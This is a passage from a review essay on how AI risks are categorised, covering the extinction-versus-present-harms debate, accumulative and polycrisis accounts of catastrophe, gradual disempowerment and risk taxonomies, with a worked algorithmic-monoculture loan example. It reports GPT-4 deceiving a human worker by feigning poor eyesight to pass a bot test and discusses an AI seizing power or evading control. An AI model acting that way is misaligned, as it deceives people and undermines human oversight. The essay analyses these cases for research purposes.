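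One well-known story supports the critics. OpenAI's "system card" for GPT-4, a document about the model's training and failures, describes the model hiring a human worker and pretending to have poor eyesight to get past an online test meant to keep out bots. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that the card left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the experiment. The article suggests that a company might make its product sound scarier than it is because fear is good advertising. The omission still affects how the story is told, and even the sceptical Brookings commentary retells it as though the researchers had given the model no guidance.

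This is a good reason to check what companies report about their own models, but it is not evidence that a superintelligent system would be safe. A speaker's motive matters to the extent that listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. Nobody has to trust OpenAI in order to judge the argument that a machine will do better at most goals if it stays switched on. Many of the people giving warnings also do not sell AI. In their *TIME* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan note that more than 100 AI professors backed the May 2023 statement. Professors have careers and research grants to protect, but that is a different interest from the one *Nature*'s editors described.

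Companies can also profit by downplaying danger, as most industries do. Talk of extinction has sometimes led to proposals for stricter regulation. One of Bareis and colleagues' own examples is SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement, helped draft. It would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed it. The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 fit the critics' account better, and Hanna and Bender call them "toothless".

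*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if the executives who signed the statement believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments. The executives could answer that less careful rivals would carry on, or that the danger lay further off. Both answers are convenient, and people may reasonably doubt the executives' sincerity, but they could be insincere and still be right about the risk.

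### Whether "AGI" can define a class of risk

The fourth argument has many supporters. Bareis and colleagues say AGI is "notoriously ill-defined" in the papers they read, and think it is more of a mindset than a theory. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) observes that the idea has attracted unprecedented investment and political attention without a clear definition. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, uses the full title of his *Journal of Cyber Policy* article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) to call AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance".

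Gebru and Torres object to the vagueness of AGI on safety grounds. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate systems with specific applications. If a system is supposed to do anything at all, they argue, nobody can design tests to establish what people should and should not use it for. They want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

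Bostrom and Yudkowsky started from almost the same premise as Gebru and Torres, that nobody can check how a general system behaves in every context, and Aguirre's preference for narrower tools leads to similar advice. The two sides therefore agree on this engineering point more than their writing suggests. They differ about what an untested general system might do. Gebru and Torres point to the harm it does to marginalised people now, while Aguirre points to the loss of human control later.

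The lack of a definition of AGI is a problem for forecasts and laws. Several of the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed cite a survey in which experts gave human-level AI, on average, a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. Chen, Belkin and colleagues think it is already here, but Salvaggio (2026) disputes their claim in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. People who disagree about whether AGI exists will also disagree about whether a forecast of it came true and when a law about it should apply.

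Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, warn that even critics of AGI may treat it as a more uniform idea than it is. For example, a good argument against conscious machines does not apply to a definition of AGI based on the range of tasks a system can do.

More importantly, existential risk does not depend on the term "AGI". Bostrom defined it by the outcome, and Critch and Krueger thought a system could become unstoppable without being general. The fourth argument therefore weakens the usual pairing of existential risk with AGI more than it weakens the existential category, because without a clear threshold for AGI, nobody can say that existential risk begins there.

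### The distraction hypothesis

Critics who hold any of these views often add that talk of extinction does harm by drawing attention away from other problems. This claim, the distraction hypothesis, is that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms below what it would otherwise have been. It could be true even if extinction is likely, and false even if the danger is imaginary. It has three versions:

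- The public version is that people who hear warnings of extinction become less concerned about harms such as bias and lost privacy, or less willing to support action against them.
- According to the funding version, money and researchers' time go to existential risk that would otherwise have gone to present harms.
- In the regulatory version, lawmakers and agencies do less about present harms, either because existential risk takes up their time or because companies use it to shape the rules in their favour.

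El Louadi claims that concern with superintelligence misdirects funding, lets the biggest firms pose as the only credible guardians of safety, and leads the public to accept present harms in order to avoid an apocalypse. But his example of misdirected funding is the rising cost of AI research and development in general. That is mostly spending on building AI, so it doesn't show that work on extinction took money from work on bias. His point about the public identifies something a simple opinion poll could miss, because people might stay just as worried about surveillance and still decide to put up with it.

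Bareis and colleagues give a more general reason to expect distraction. Attention is limited, they argue, so resources spent on one possible future must come from another future or a present problem. This is true of a fixed budget or an afternoon of parliamentary debate, but less obviously true of AI policy as a whole, because an alarming story might attract people and money that would otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI.

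The three versions also need different evidence. An experiment can test the public version by showing warnings of extinction to some people and not to others. Researchers testing the funding version would need to find out what donors and universities would have paid for instead. Evidence for the regulatory version would have to come from the history of particular laws, including whether rules on present harms were dropped or weakened to make room for rules on catastrophe.

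## The view that ordinary harms can add up to an existential catastrophe

Some writers argue that harms a society could survive one at a time may combine into an existential catastrophe, or may weaken the society so much that it cannot survive something else. They think most people in both camps of the dispute over priorities draw the line in the wrong place when they treat bias and lost privacy as one kind of problem and extinction as another. If they are right, some work on present harms is also work on existential risk, and the two camps have less to argue about.

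### Decisive and accumulative risk

Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns differed from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses this remark as an example of the separation between existential risks and ordinary harms, which she rejects. She thinks people make this separation because they consider only one of the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

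In the familiar way, which she calls "decisive", a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence that wipes out humanity in pursuit of making as many paperclips as possible. Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", not a series of events that are bad in total.

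Her alternative is "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's ability to absorb a shock and recover, until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission does very little by itself.

To explain how the harms interact, Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads to others and may grow, as when one power station fails and the others overload. Some effects also feed back into their causes. For example, a government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and it responds with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions further. As these effects build up, society becomes less able to correct itself, so the next disturbance does more damage. Eventually even a modest disturbance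 may be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, without any single AI system being superintelligent or affecting everything at once.

### The "perfect storm" scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 scenario called "MISTER", for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. People censor themselves because they assume that somebody is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.

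The collapse then happens in stages:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once and leaves billions of people in the dark.
2. Financial markets, which AI-driven manipulation had already made unstable, crash.
3. Protests and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people so divided and distrustful that attempts to restore order fail.
4. AI systems in health care and communications, whose errors used to be minor, start to fail in the abnormal conditions.
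5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
6. The damage becomes so widespread that civilisation may never recover.

The scenario explains clearly why a distrustful, unequal society would cope badly with a blackout, but it is less convincing about how the collapse begins and ends. An attack that cut off power to three continents would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the accumulated harms. Kasirzadeh also gives little reason why the survivors could not rebuild over the following centuries. She presents the story as a thought experiment and wants researchers to test the idea with computer simulations.

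### AI as a factor in other risks

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, had already made the more modest claim that AI could make some other existential catastrophe more likely, or make people less able to respond to one, even if AI never ended civilisation itself. Ord calls anything that does this an existential risk factor. His example is a war between great powers, which humanity would probably survive but which might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

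One of their pathways runs from AI to nuclear war. Governments come to believe that their economic and military power depends on AI, and each fears that a rival will get ahead. This leads to an arms race, which discourages cooperation and encourages investment in autonomous weapons. AI may also help one state steal another's secrets or protect its own, which could upset the balance of power between them. If the rivalry becomes military, a nuclear first strike becomes more likely. A nuclear war could then cause a "nuclear winter", in which the climate cools and harvests fail. The resulting famine might lead to human extinction.

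Another pathway begins with social media. Companies that make their money from advertising use recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, to keep people on their sites. Content that makes people angry keeps them there, so the systems promote it, and they also show users more of what they already believe. Misinformation spreads and people lose trust in public institutions. When a pandemic arrives, fewer people quarantine, wear masks or accept a vaccine, so more die from the disease. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to the conspiracy theories about vaccines that spread during COVID-19.

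In Kasirzadeh's account, AI harms bring society to the point of collapse. Here the collapse comes from a danger that people already consider existential, and AI makes it more likely. This is easier to defend, but it also limits how much risk AI can add. Suppose that the chance of a civilisation-ending pandemic this century is one in 1,000, and that distrust caused by AI raises it by half. Distrust then adds one chance in 2,000. Anybody who thinks such a pandemic is extremely unlikely should also think that distrust adds very little risk in this way.

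Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen map such pathways but do not quantify the links. They also deliberately leave out most of the ways AI could reduce existential risks, so their map cannot show whether AI raises or lowers those risks overall.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a society could also lose control of its future without any shock or collapse. Economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because institutions need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

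If AI could do nearly all of this work better or more cheaply, institutions would no longer need people. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to those that did not, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on investments or state payments but have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs, and this could end in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it had chosen.

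Fixing one part of the problem could make another part worse. If a government taxed the profits of AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

This mechanism is quite different from Kasirzadeh's, in which institutions stop working. Here they may work very well, but for purposes that have little to do with people. A society could therefore be losing control even if it recovers from every blackout.

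Some people doubt that such a loss would be bad. In a comment under Kulveit's (2025) forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. But the aristocrats lost power to other humans, in a society whose institutions still needed human workers and soldiers. This need protected people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to disappear.

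Another objection is that people with trustworthy AI advisers could ask them whether humans were losing control, and then change course. This would help less if the main problem were competition rather than ignorance, because a company that took the advice would still have to compete with one that ignored it.

### Polycrisis

The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks the argument into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these will interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of the separate harms, and the result will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is likely. He starts from a fairly ordinary future in which no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has limitless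 goals like the paperclip maximiser's.

The harms interact mainly because some of them make society worse at dealing with the others. Bales describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and attention, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can protect themselves from many of the harms, so those with the most power have less reason to act.
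- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

He then suggests three ways this weakened condition could lead to existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain lasting control over everyone else. People could hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody was in charge, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Or an AI could seize power, which would take less ability if society had already given it a lot of power and could not agree on how to stop it.

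Bales regards his account and Kasirzadeh's as complementary. She combines an abstract analysis with a detailed story, while he looks for general mechanisms and supports them with research on subjects such as inequality and political unrest. The catastrophes he describes also don't require the triggering event in her account, since a lasting dictatorship could develop gradually. His third route gives even people who think that only an AI takeover would be existential a reason to care about disinformation.

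He acknowledges that his choice of cases makes the outlook bleaker. Harms can also offset one another. For example, a dramatic AI accident might persuade a government to regulate AI carefully and so prevent other harms.

### Discrimination and lost trust as test cases

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's unfair mortgage algorithm is clearly not an existential risk, because humanity's long-term potential would survive it. For widespread discrimination to meet Bostrom's definition by way of a collapse, all of the following would have to be true:

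1. Biased systems spread through lending, hiring and policing in most of the world, and they make similar mistakes, so people whom one institution rejects cannot go to another.
2. The injustice damages something that everyone relies on, such as trust in the courts or willingness to cooperate in an emergency.
3. Lawsuits, elections and journalism fail to correct the problem in time.
4. A shock arrives that a fairer society would have survived, and this one collapses.
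5. The survivors never recover.

The first condition is believable if many institutions buy their software from the same few companies. Bales's research on inequality and unrest gives some support to the second. There is less historical support for the fourth, because slavery and apartheid were official discrimination on a huge scale and lasted for generations without bringing down civilisation.

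That record suggests a different danger: an unjust society might be too stable. If AI helped a ruling group oppress everyone else forever, the result would fit Ord's idea of an unrecoverable dystopia without any collapse. But to make their rule permanent, the group would need surveillance and automated force that nobody anywhere in the world could overcome, and biased lending software would not provide that. Kasirzadeh does not give discrimination a central place either. She lists it among social risks, but in the MISTER scenario it appears only as part of rights infringement.

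Lost trust is a stronger candidate because it affects how people respond to almost any emergency, but the evidence for the early links is mixed. Bales notes that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on election results so far. A disease that could end civilisation would also be harder to dismiss as a hoax than COVID-19 was, so distrust might matter less in the worst cases. And if a few countries kept enough trust to control the disease, they could help rebuild the rest.

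In both cases the weakest link is permanence. Suppose that each of the first four conditions has an even chance of being met, given the ones before it. The chance of meeting all four is then one in 16. If the survivors have a one in 100 chance of never recovering, the whole chain has this probability:

(1/2)⁴ × 1/100 = 1/1,600

If the last chance were one in two, the answer would be one in 32. These numbers are invented, but the answer depends heavily on the condition with the least evidence. Under Price's "low bar" rule, even one in 1,600 would be too high to ignore. Still, "risk factor" describes both discrimination and lost trust better than "existential risk", because neither would be enough to end civilisation on its own.

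### Whether societies would recover

The most obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has carried on. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly disrupted life everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks spread fast, but most of the economies it disrupted also recovered.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, extends the objection by arguing that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that worsens the risks but omit feedback that would limit them. People who lose their jobs or freedom tend to organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI. Countries also adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, so Jedlička doubts that they would all decline together.

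This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries, but she doesn't explain why they would keep falling short. Jedlička doesn't promise that resistance would succeed. He expects serious and possibly violent conflict. He also warns against survivorship bias, because although societies have often escaped technological traps, that doesn't guarantee they would escape when facing machines more capable than people.

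Kulveit and colleagues have a better answer than Kasirzadeh's. They say that terrible regimes of the past depended on people, which gave people some influence and meant that regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A strike, for example, works because the employer needs the workers. If AI replaced workers, police and soldiers, past recoveries would be much weaker evidence about the future. However, this answer assumes that AI replaces almost everyone whose cooperation matters, which is a far stronger assumption than the spread of biased software or disinformation. It therefore does little to support the claim that those harms alone could be existential.

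### Whether the category has any limits

Almost every harm adds a little to inequality or distrust. If any such contribution were enough to make something an existential risk, the term would apply even to a badly designed parking app and would no longer be useful for distinguishing one danger from another.

There are signs of this kind of growth. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists mass unemployment and "enfeeblement" among accumulative risks. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) cites Kasirzadeh in arguing that less widely shared prosperity and poorer learning could set off a chain of effects that ends in catastrophe. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, go further and apply "accumulative AI risk" to harms with no existential outcome. One of their examples is a person who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement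 proves that other people can't be trusted, and always gets a sympathetic answer. They do not claim such harms are as severe as extinction, so their usage is reasonable, but it means "accumulative" no longer implies "existential".

Kasirzadeh says that not every social risk has existential implications. Her hypothesis covers only "critically significant" ones, but she leaves others to work out the threshold. A stricter test would require a complete path from the harm to a permanent loss, including a reason why people could not recover. The parking app and most cases of unfair lending would fail that test. AI-powered surveillance would at least be a serious candidate, because it could help a dictatorship prevent the resistance that might otherwise end it.

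### What to fix first

Kasirzadeh thinks that if all these harms are connected, the complexity is an advantage, because governments will know to watch for combinations of harms that separate regulators would miss. She suggests that bodies in different sectors share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system, while a central authority oversees the most advanced AI. It may still be hard to know where to start, and she accepts that researchers need to work out which warning signs to look for.

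Causes are also hard to establish. Li and colleagues point out that if someone becomes lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be contributing to the loneliness, or the person may be using it because they are lonely.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer a rough ranking based on their map. Rivalry between states affects five of the six existential dangers on it, while the changing relationship between states and their citizens affects only one, a stable repressive regime. They call this ranking speculative, and a simple count ignores how strong each link is, so one strong link to a stable repressive regime could matter more than five weak links.

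Bales tentatively suggests starting with the concentration of power, since it plays a part in all three of his routes, and with anything that damages society's ability to think and act together. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) focuses more on what happens after AI displaces workers, and recommends managing its integration into society and ensuring that people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues' example of state payments shows why this might not be enough, since people would also need some power over the government that paid them.

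These suggestions favour measures that keep mistakes correctable, such as independent courts and limits on how much power one company or ministry can hold. A government could adopt these measures without deciding whether ordinary harms can end in an existential catastrophe. The suggestions are much less help to a regulator deciding whether to investigate biased lending or a data leak. That regulator would do better to compare how many people each affects and how severe the harm is than to guess which is more likely to contribute to the end of civilisation.

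## The view that two categories are too few

Some researchers want to replace the paired labels with more dimensions or a long list of specific harms, because we can know that a system is narrow and that humanity would survive its mistakes without knowing much about how many people those mistakes hurt, how badly or for how long. These researchers mostly accept that the labels mean something, but they object that each label combines several questions, so people who use it can disagree without noticing what they disagree about.

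### Four questions inside "near-term" and "long-term"

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined the labels that Baum and others had used for the two camps. They found four questions in them:

- **Capabilities:** is the concern about today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** is it about effects on society now or far in the future?
- **Certainty:** do people understand the problem fairly well, or is it speculative?
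- **Extremity:** does the researcher care about effects of every size, or mainly very large ones?

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat capabilities and impacts as two possible meanings of "near-term", and certainty and extremity as people's reasons for choosing one topic over another.

Writers sometimes define near-term and long-term issues by different criteria. In a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by when their effects arrive, as those that society is "grappling with today". He defined long-term issues by AI's capabilities, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is much more advanced. A problem that today's systems will cause in thirty years fits neither definition.

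The same confusion can obscure what people disagree about. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument does not assume that superintelligence is close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important it is to work on the problem now and whether such work can achieve anything yet. Andrew Ng expressed doubt on the latter point when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

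Etzioni's survey was still relevant because if superintelligence were a century away, later researchers would know more about it, which is a reason to wait. But the conclusion that we should wait needs its own argument, and Bostrom could accept the survey and reject that conclusion.

Plotting capabilities against impacts also draws attention to the lasting effects of fairly ordinary systems, a neglected topic. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and how applications that need a lot of personal data are changing what people expect to keep private. They place most of their own research in this area. Kasirzadeh and Bales later looked for ways such systems could lead to catastrophe.

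The four dimensions do not include generality, and "advanced" does not cover it, since a model may predict protein shapes better than any human and do nothing else. Extremity measures scale but doesn't mark the point beyond which humanity could not recover. The four dimensions therefore replace "near-term" and "long-term" better than they replace the two distinctions behind the four-way grid.

### Matching issues to technologies

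Stahl's *Ethical Issues of AI* (2021) starts from the concerns of people who work with AI. It draws on ten case studies of organisations that use AI, with 42 interviewees, and on a survey that asked 250 experts for the three most important ethical or human rights issues raised by AI or big data. The survey produced 41 usable responses. After merging similar answers, the researchers had 39 issues, ranging from lack of privacy to the "awakening" of AI.

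Stahl then matched these issues to three concepts of AI. Machine learning is opaque and needs large datasets, so it raises problems of bias, privacy and reliability. AI can also mean large systems of many technologies and the institutions that use them. These raise issues of "living in a digital world", such as unemployment and concentrated economic power. AGI raises "metaphysical" issues, such as whether a machine could be morally responsible for what it does. He calls the mapping a heuristic, because real systems don't divide neatly into these three concepts.

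The digital-world group is useful because it includes harms that no single system causes. A search engine may work exactly as its makers intended and still determine which options people know they have. The metaphysical group no longer works as well. Stahl did not expect anything that most experts would accept as AGI for decades and considered these issues not particularly urgent. But today's general systems use machine learning, so one chatbot can raise issues from all three groups. The metaphysical group also includes both the destruction of humanity and puzzles about machine morality, although losing control of a machine would be a practical problem for a government.

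In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the philosopher Vincent Müller suggests a looser arrangement, in which the field could be seen as "a matrix of ethical issues vs. technologies". Rows might be issues such as privacy and fairness, and columns might be technologies such as chatbots and care robots. Such a grid would allow for extinction risk from more than one kind of machine. Müller doesn't fill it in, and he orders his entry by issue, with superintelligence and existential risk as one of ten debates.

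He adds that people's backgrounds affect which problems they consider important. Racial discrimination is more prominent in some societies, while superintelligence perhaps seems more central to people in rich, peaceful ones.

Müller also objects to treating AI ethics entirely as a matter of risk, because some harms have already happened and some ethical considerations are not about consequences. If a bank refuses a woman a loan because she is black, it has wronged her even if another bank lends her the money the next day. A scheme based only on the size of the damage would give this wrong very little weight.

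### What 74 existing frameworks cover

The most thorough attempt at a full list of AI risks is a database of 1,725 risks, which researchers at MIT, the University of Queensland and elsewhere compiled from 74 documents, each with its own classification. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest published version.

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus and seven preprint servers for frameworks, taxonomies and reviews of AI risk. They also followed citations and asked experts for suggestions, which brought the total to 17,288 records. Reviewers screened 7,945 of these using software that learned from their choices and ranked the most promising papers first. They stopped when the software was no longer finding relevant papers, read 91 documents in full, and kept 43. By December 2025 people had recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified.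 The team excluded frameworks that covered only one sector or one category of risk, and documents that weren't in English.

The researchers recorded each risk as its original authors had presented it, then sorted the risks in two ways. Each time they started with a published classification and revised it until it fitted. The causal classification has three codes, with these shares of the risks that contained enough information:

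- **Entity** is who or what causes the harm: humans (38%), AI (42%), or an interaction between them or an unclear cause (20%).
- **Intent** is whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal: intentional (35%), unintentional (35%) or unclear (30%).
- **Timing** is when the risk occurs: before deployment (13%), after it (62%), or both or unclear (25%).

The most common combination, at 18%, was intentional human action after deployment. Unintentional harm by a deployed AI system came next, at 14%.

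The other classification sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The percentages below are the shares of documents that mention each one.

| Domain | Documents | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | Unfair discrimination (63%); toxic content (33%); unequal performance across groups (16%) |
| Privacy and security | 67% | Loss of privacy (56%); security weaknesses and attacks (34%) |
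| Misinformation | 47% | False information (37%); loss of a shared reality (16%) |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | Disinformation and surveillance (51%); cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%); fraud and manipulation (37%) |
| Human-computer interaction | 52% | Overreliance (33%); loss of human agency (34%) |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 77% | Concentrated power (41%); inequality and worse jobs (44%); devalued human effort (32%); competitive pressure (21%); governance failure (27%); environmental harm (38%) |
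| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | AI pursuing its own goals (49%); dangerous capabilities (26%); lack of capability or robustness (56%); lack of transparency (30%); AI welfare and rights (3%); multi-agent risks (7%) |

The median document covered eight of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 20. These figures measure how often people write about a risk, so a low figure may only mean that the topic is new. Almost nobody includes AI welfare, but Slattery and colleagues think it deserves attention until people can confidently rule out sentience in increasingly advanced systems.

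Neither classification codes risks by generality or existential severity. The researchers did record what type of AI each document discussed. Twenty-seven documents never explicitly defined it, 13 were about large language models and four were about AGI. But because the type was recorded for each document rather than each risk, it can't be used to count how many of the 1,725 risks come from narrow systems. Recording it for individual risks seems feasible, since CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers from the same MIT project have sorted more than 1,000 governance documents by categories that include "AI system technical scope".

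Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture the severity or likelihood of risks, or how risks interact. A single subdomain therefore includes both cheaper malware and biological weapons, and the safety domain includes both an AI that evades human control and one that fails on unfamiliar data. The database does not test the usual pairing of general systems with existential risk.

The percentages are also less exact than they look. A single reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the team where relevant, and assigned it to only one domain even if it fitted several. The team has not formally tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way.

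### Three categories for general-purpose AI

Governments have a much shorter list in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts. Carina Prunkl, who had proposed the four dimensions with Jess Whittlestone, was one of its two lead writers. The report sorts risks into three categories:

- **Malicious use** covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
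- **Malfunctions** cover unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks** come from widespread use across society and the economy, and cover effects on jobs and human autonomy.

These categories point to different remedies. Better testing may prevent a malfunction, but it won't save the job of someone a reliable system can replace. But the categories don't separate existential risks from others, since loss of control is in the same category as made-up facts and faulty code.

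The report can manage with three categories partly because it covers only general-purpose AI, and only "emerging risks" at the frontier of what such systems can do. The 2025 edition also discussed bias, privacy, environmental effects and copyright, but the new edition leaves these to others, including a United Nations scientific panel. This division of labour is reasonable, but anyone who mistook the report for a complete account would get the usual pairing in an extreme form, with discrimination missing entirely from the risks of general systems.

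Even "general-purpose" is defined broadly. Bengio and colleagues include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of many kinds of biological molecule, because people can adapt such models to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. But predicting protein shapes is also a standard example of what a narrow system does. Both descriptions are defensible because the tasks are varied but all within biology.

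*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses seven dimensions instead of a few fixed categories. Earlier, Turchin and Denkenberger had crossed the level of an AI system with whose actions caused the catastrophe. The seven dimensions are:

- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether the AI causes it by succeeding or by failing
- whether humans, AI or both are the source
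- whether one agent is involved or several interact
- whether the path to harm is direct or involves feedback
- whether the harm reaches outsiders
- whether it is an immediate effect or a consequence of an earlier one

This approach is useful because each answer suggests remedies. If the harm is intentional, a company can check who its customers are, and if it is accidental, investigators can analyse what failed. But the answers are not always convincing. The paper rates the reach of chemical, biological and nuclear risks as "internalized", meaning that the consequences fall mostly on those directly involved, but a pandemic would kill people with no connection to the laboratory or the model.

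### One loan model under each scheme

A biased loan model fits easily into the four-way grid as domain-specific and recoverable. Its classification is the same whether one bank uses it or nearly all of them do, but the people it rejects are affected very differently in the two cases.

Suppose a country has ten banks, each of which wrongly rejects one in five qualified black applicants. If every bank has its own model and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is:

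(1/5)¹⁰ ≈ 1/10,000,000

Now suppose that eight of the banks buy the same model and it gives each person the same answer everywhere. The applicant then has only three independent chances, one with the shared model and one with each remaining bank:

(1/5)³ = 1/125

Each bank still wrongly rejects one in five, so an auditor who checked the banks separately would find nothing new. In practice the gap would be smaller, because banks that train their own models on similar records will make some of the same mistakes.

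Researchers call this sharing "algorithmic monoculture". *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes it as a severe bottleneck, because people who keep getting the same bad decision may be shut out of many opportunities in life. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models two competing firms that can each screen people by their own method or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. It finds that sharing an algorithm carries risks even without an unexpected shock.

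*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines one version of the complaint, that excluded people could reasonably reject the whole system if a feasible, low-cost alternative would reduce exclusion instead of moving it to somebody else. The paper looks at which candidates ultimately get jobs, and argues that if even an extreme monoculture is fairly harmless, milder ones probably are too. This defence is weaker for loans, because a bank can often lend to an additional reliable borrower without refusing another, while a firm with one vacancy must reject everyone except the person it hires.

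The schemes place the shared loan model as follows:

| Scheme | Where the shared loan model goes | What this makes clear | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-way grid | Domain-specific, recoverable | Humanity would survive | How many banks use it |
| Prunkl and Whittlestone | Current capabilities; immediate and possibly lasting effects | Families refused mortgages may have less to pass on | Who could fix it |
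| Stahl | Bias under machine learning; market power under the digital world | Repairing the model would not change the market | Which problem to tackle first |
| Müller's grid | Fairness, crossed with automated decisions | A refusal can be wrong in itself | The scale of the harm |
| Slattery and colleagues | Unfair discrimination | It is a widely recognised type of harm | Severity, and links to other harms |
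| *Dimensional Characterization* | An unintended failure with later consequences | Refusals may lead to further harms | How severe they are |
| Bengio and colleagues | Outside the scope | Nothing about this case | The whole problem |

The repository gives wrongful rejection of loan applications as an example of unfair discrimination, so the domain is clear. The causal codes depend on how an author describes the event, and the same rejection may have two true descriptions with different codes. If the author writes that the model discriminates against applicants, the entity is AI and the timing is after deployment. If the author blames staff who chose biased training records, the entity is human and the timing is before deployment.

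The International AI Safety Report excludes the loan model because it is narrow, and would still exclude the case if a chatbot replaced the model, because bias is also outside the report's scope. These exclusions come from the report's scope rather than its three categories. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, uses the same three categories. It puts biases in training data under malfunctions and market concentration under systemic risks, so it would cover both the model's bias and its dominant supplier.

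None of the schemes has a category for many institutions making the same mistake about the same person. The closest categories cover concentrated power, which is a different problem. If eight banks used copies of the same free model, all eight could wrongly reject the same applicant even though nobody profited from the model.

### Whether a long list helps anyone choose

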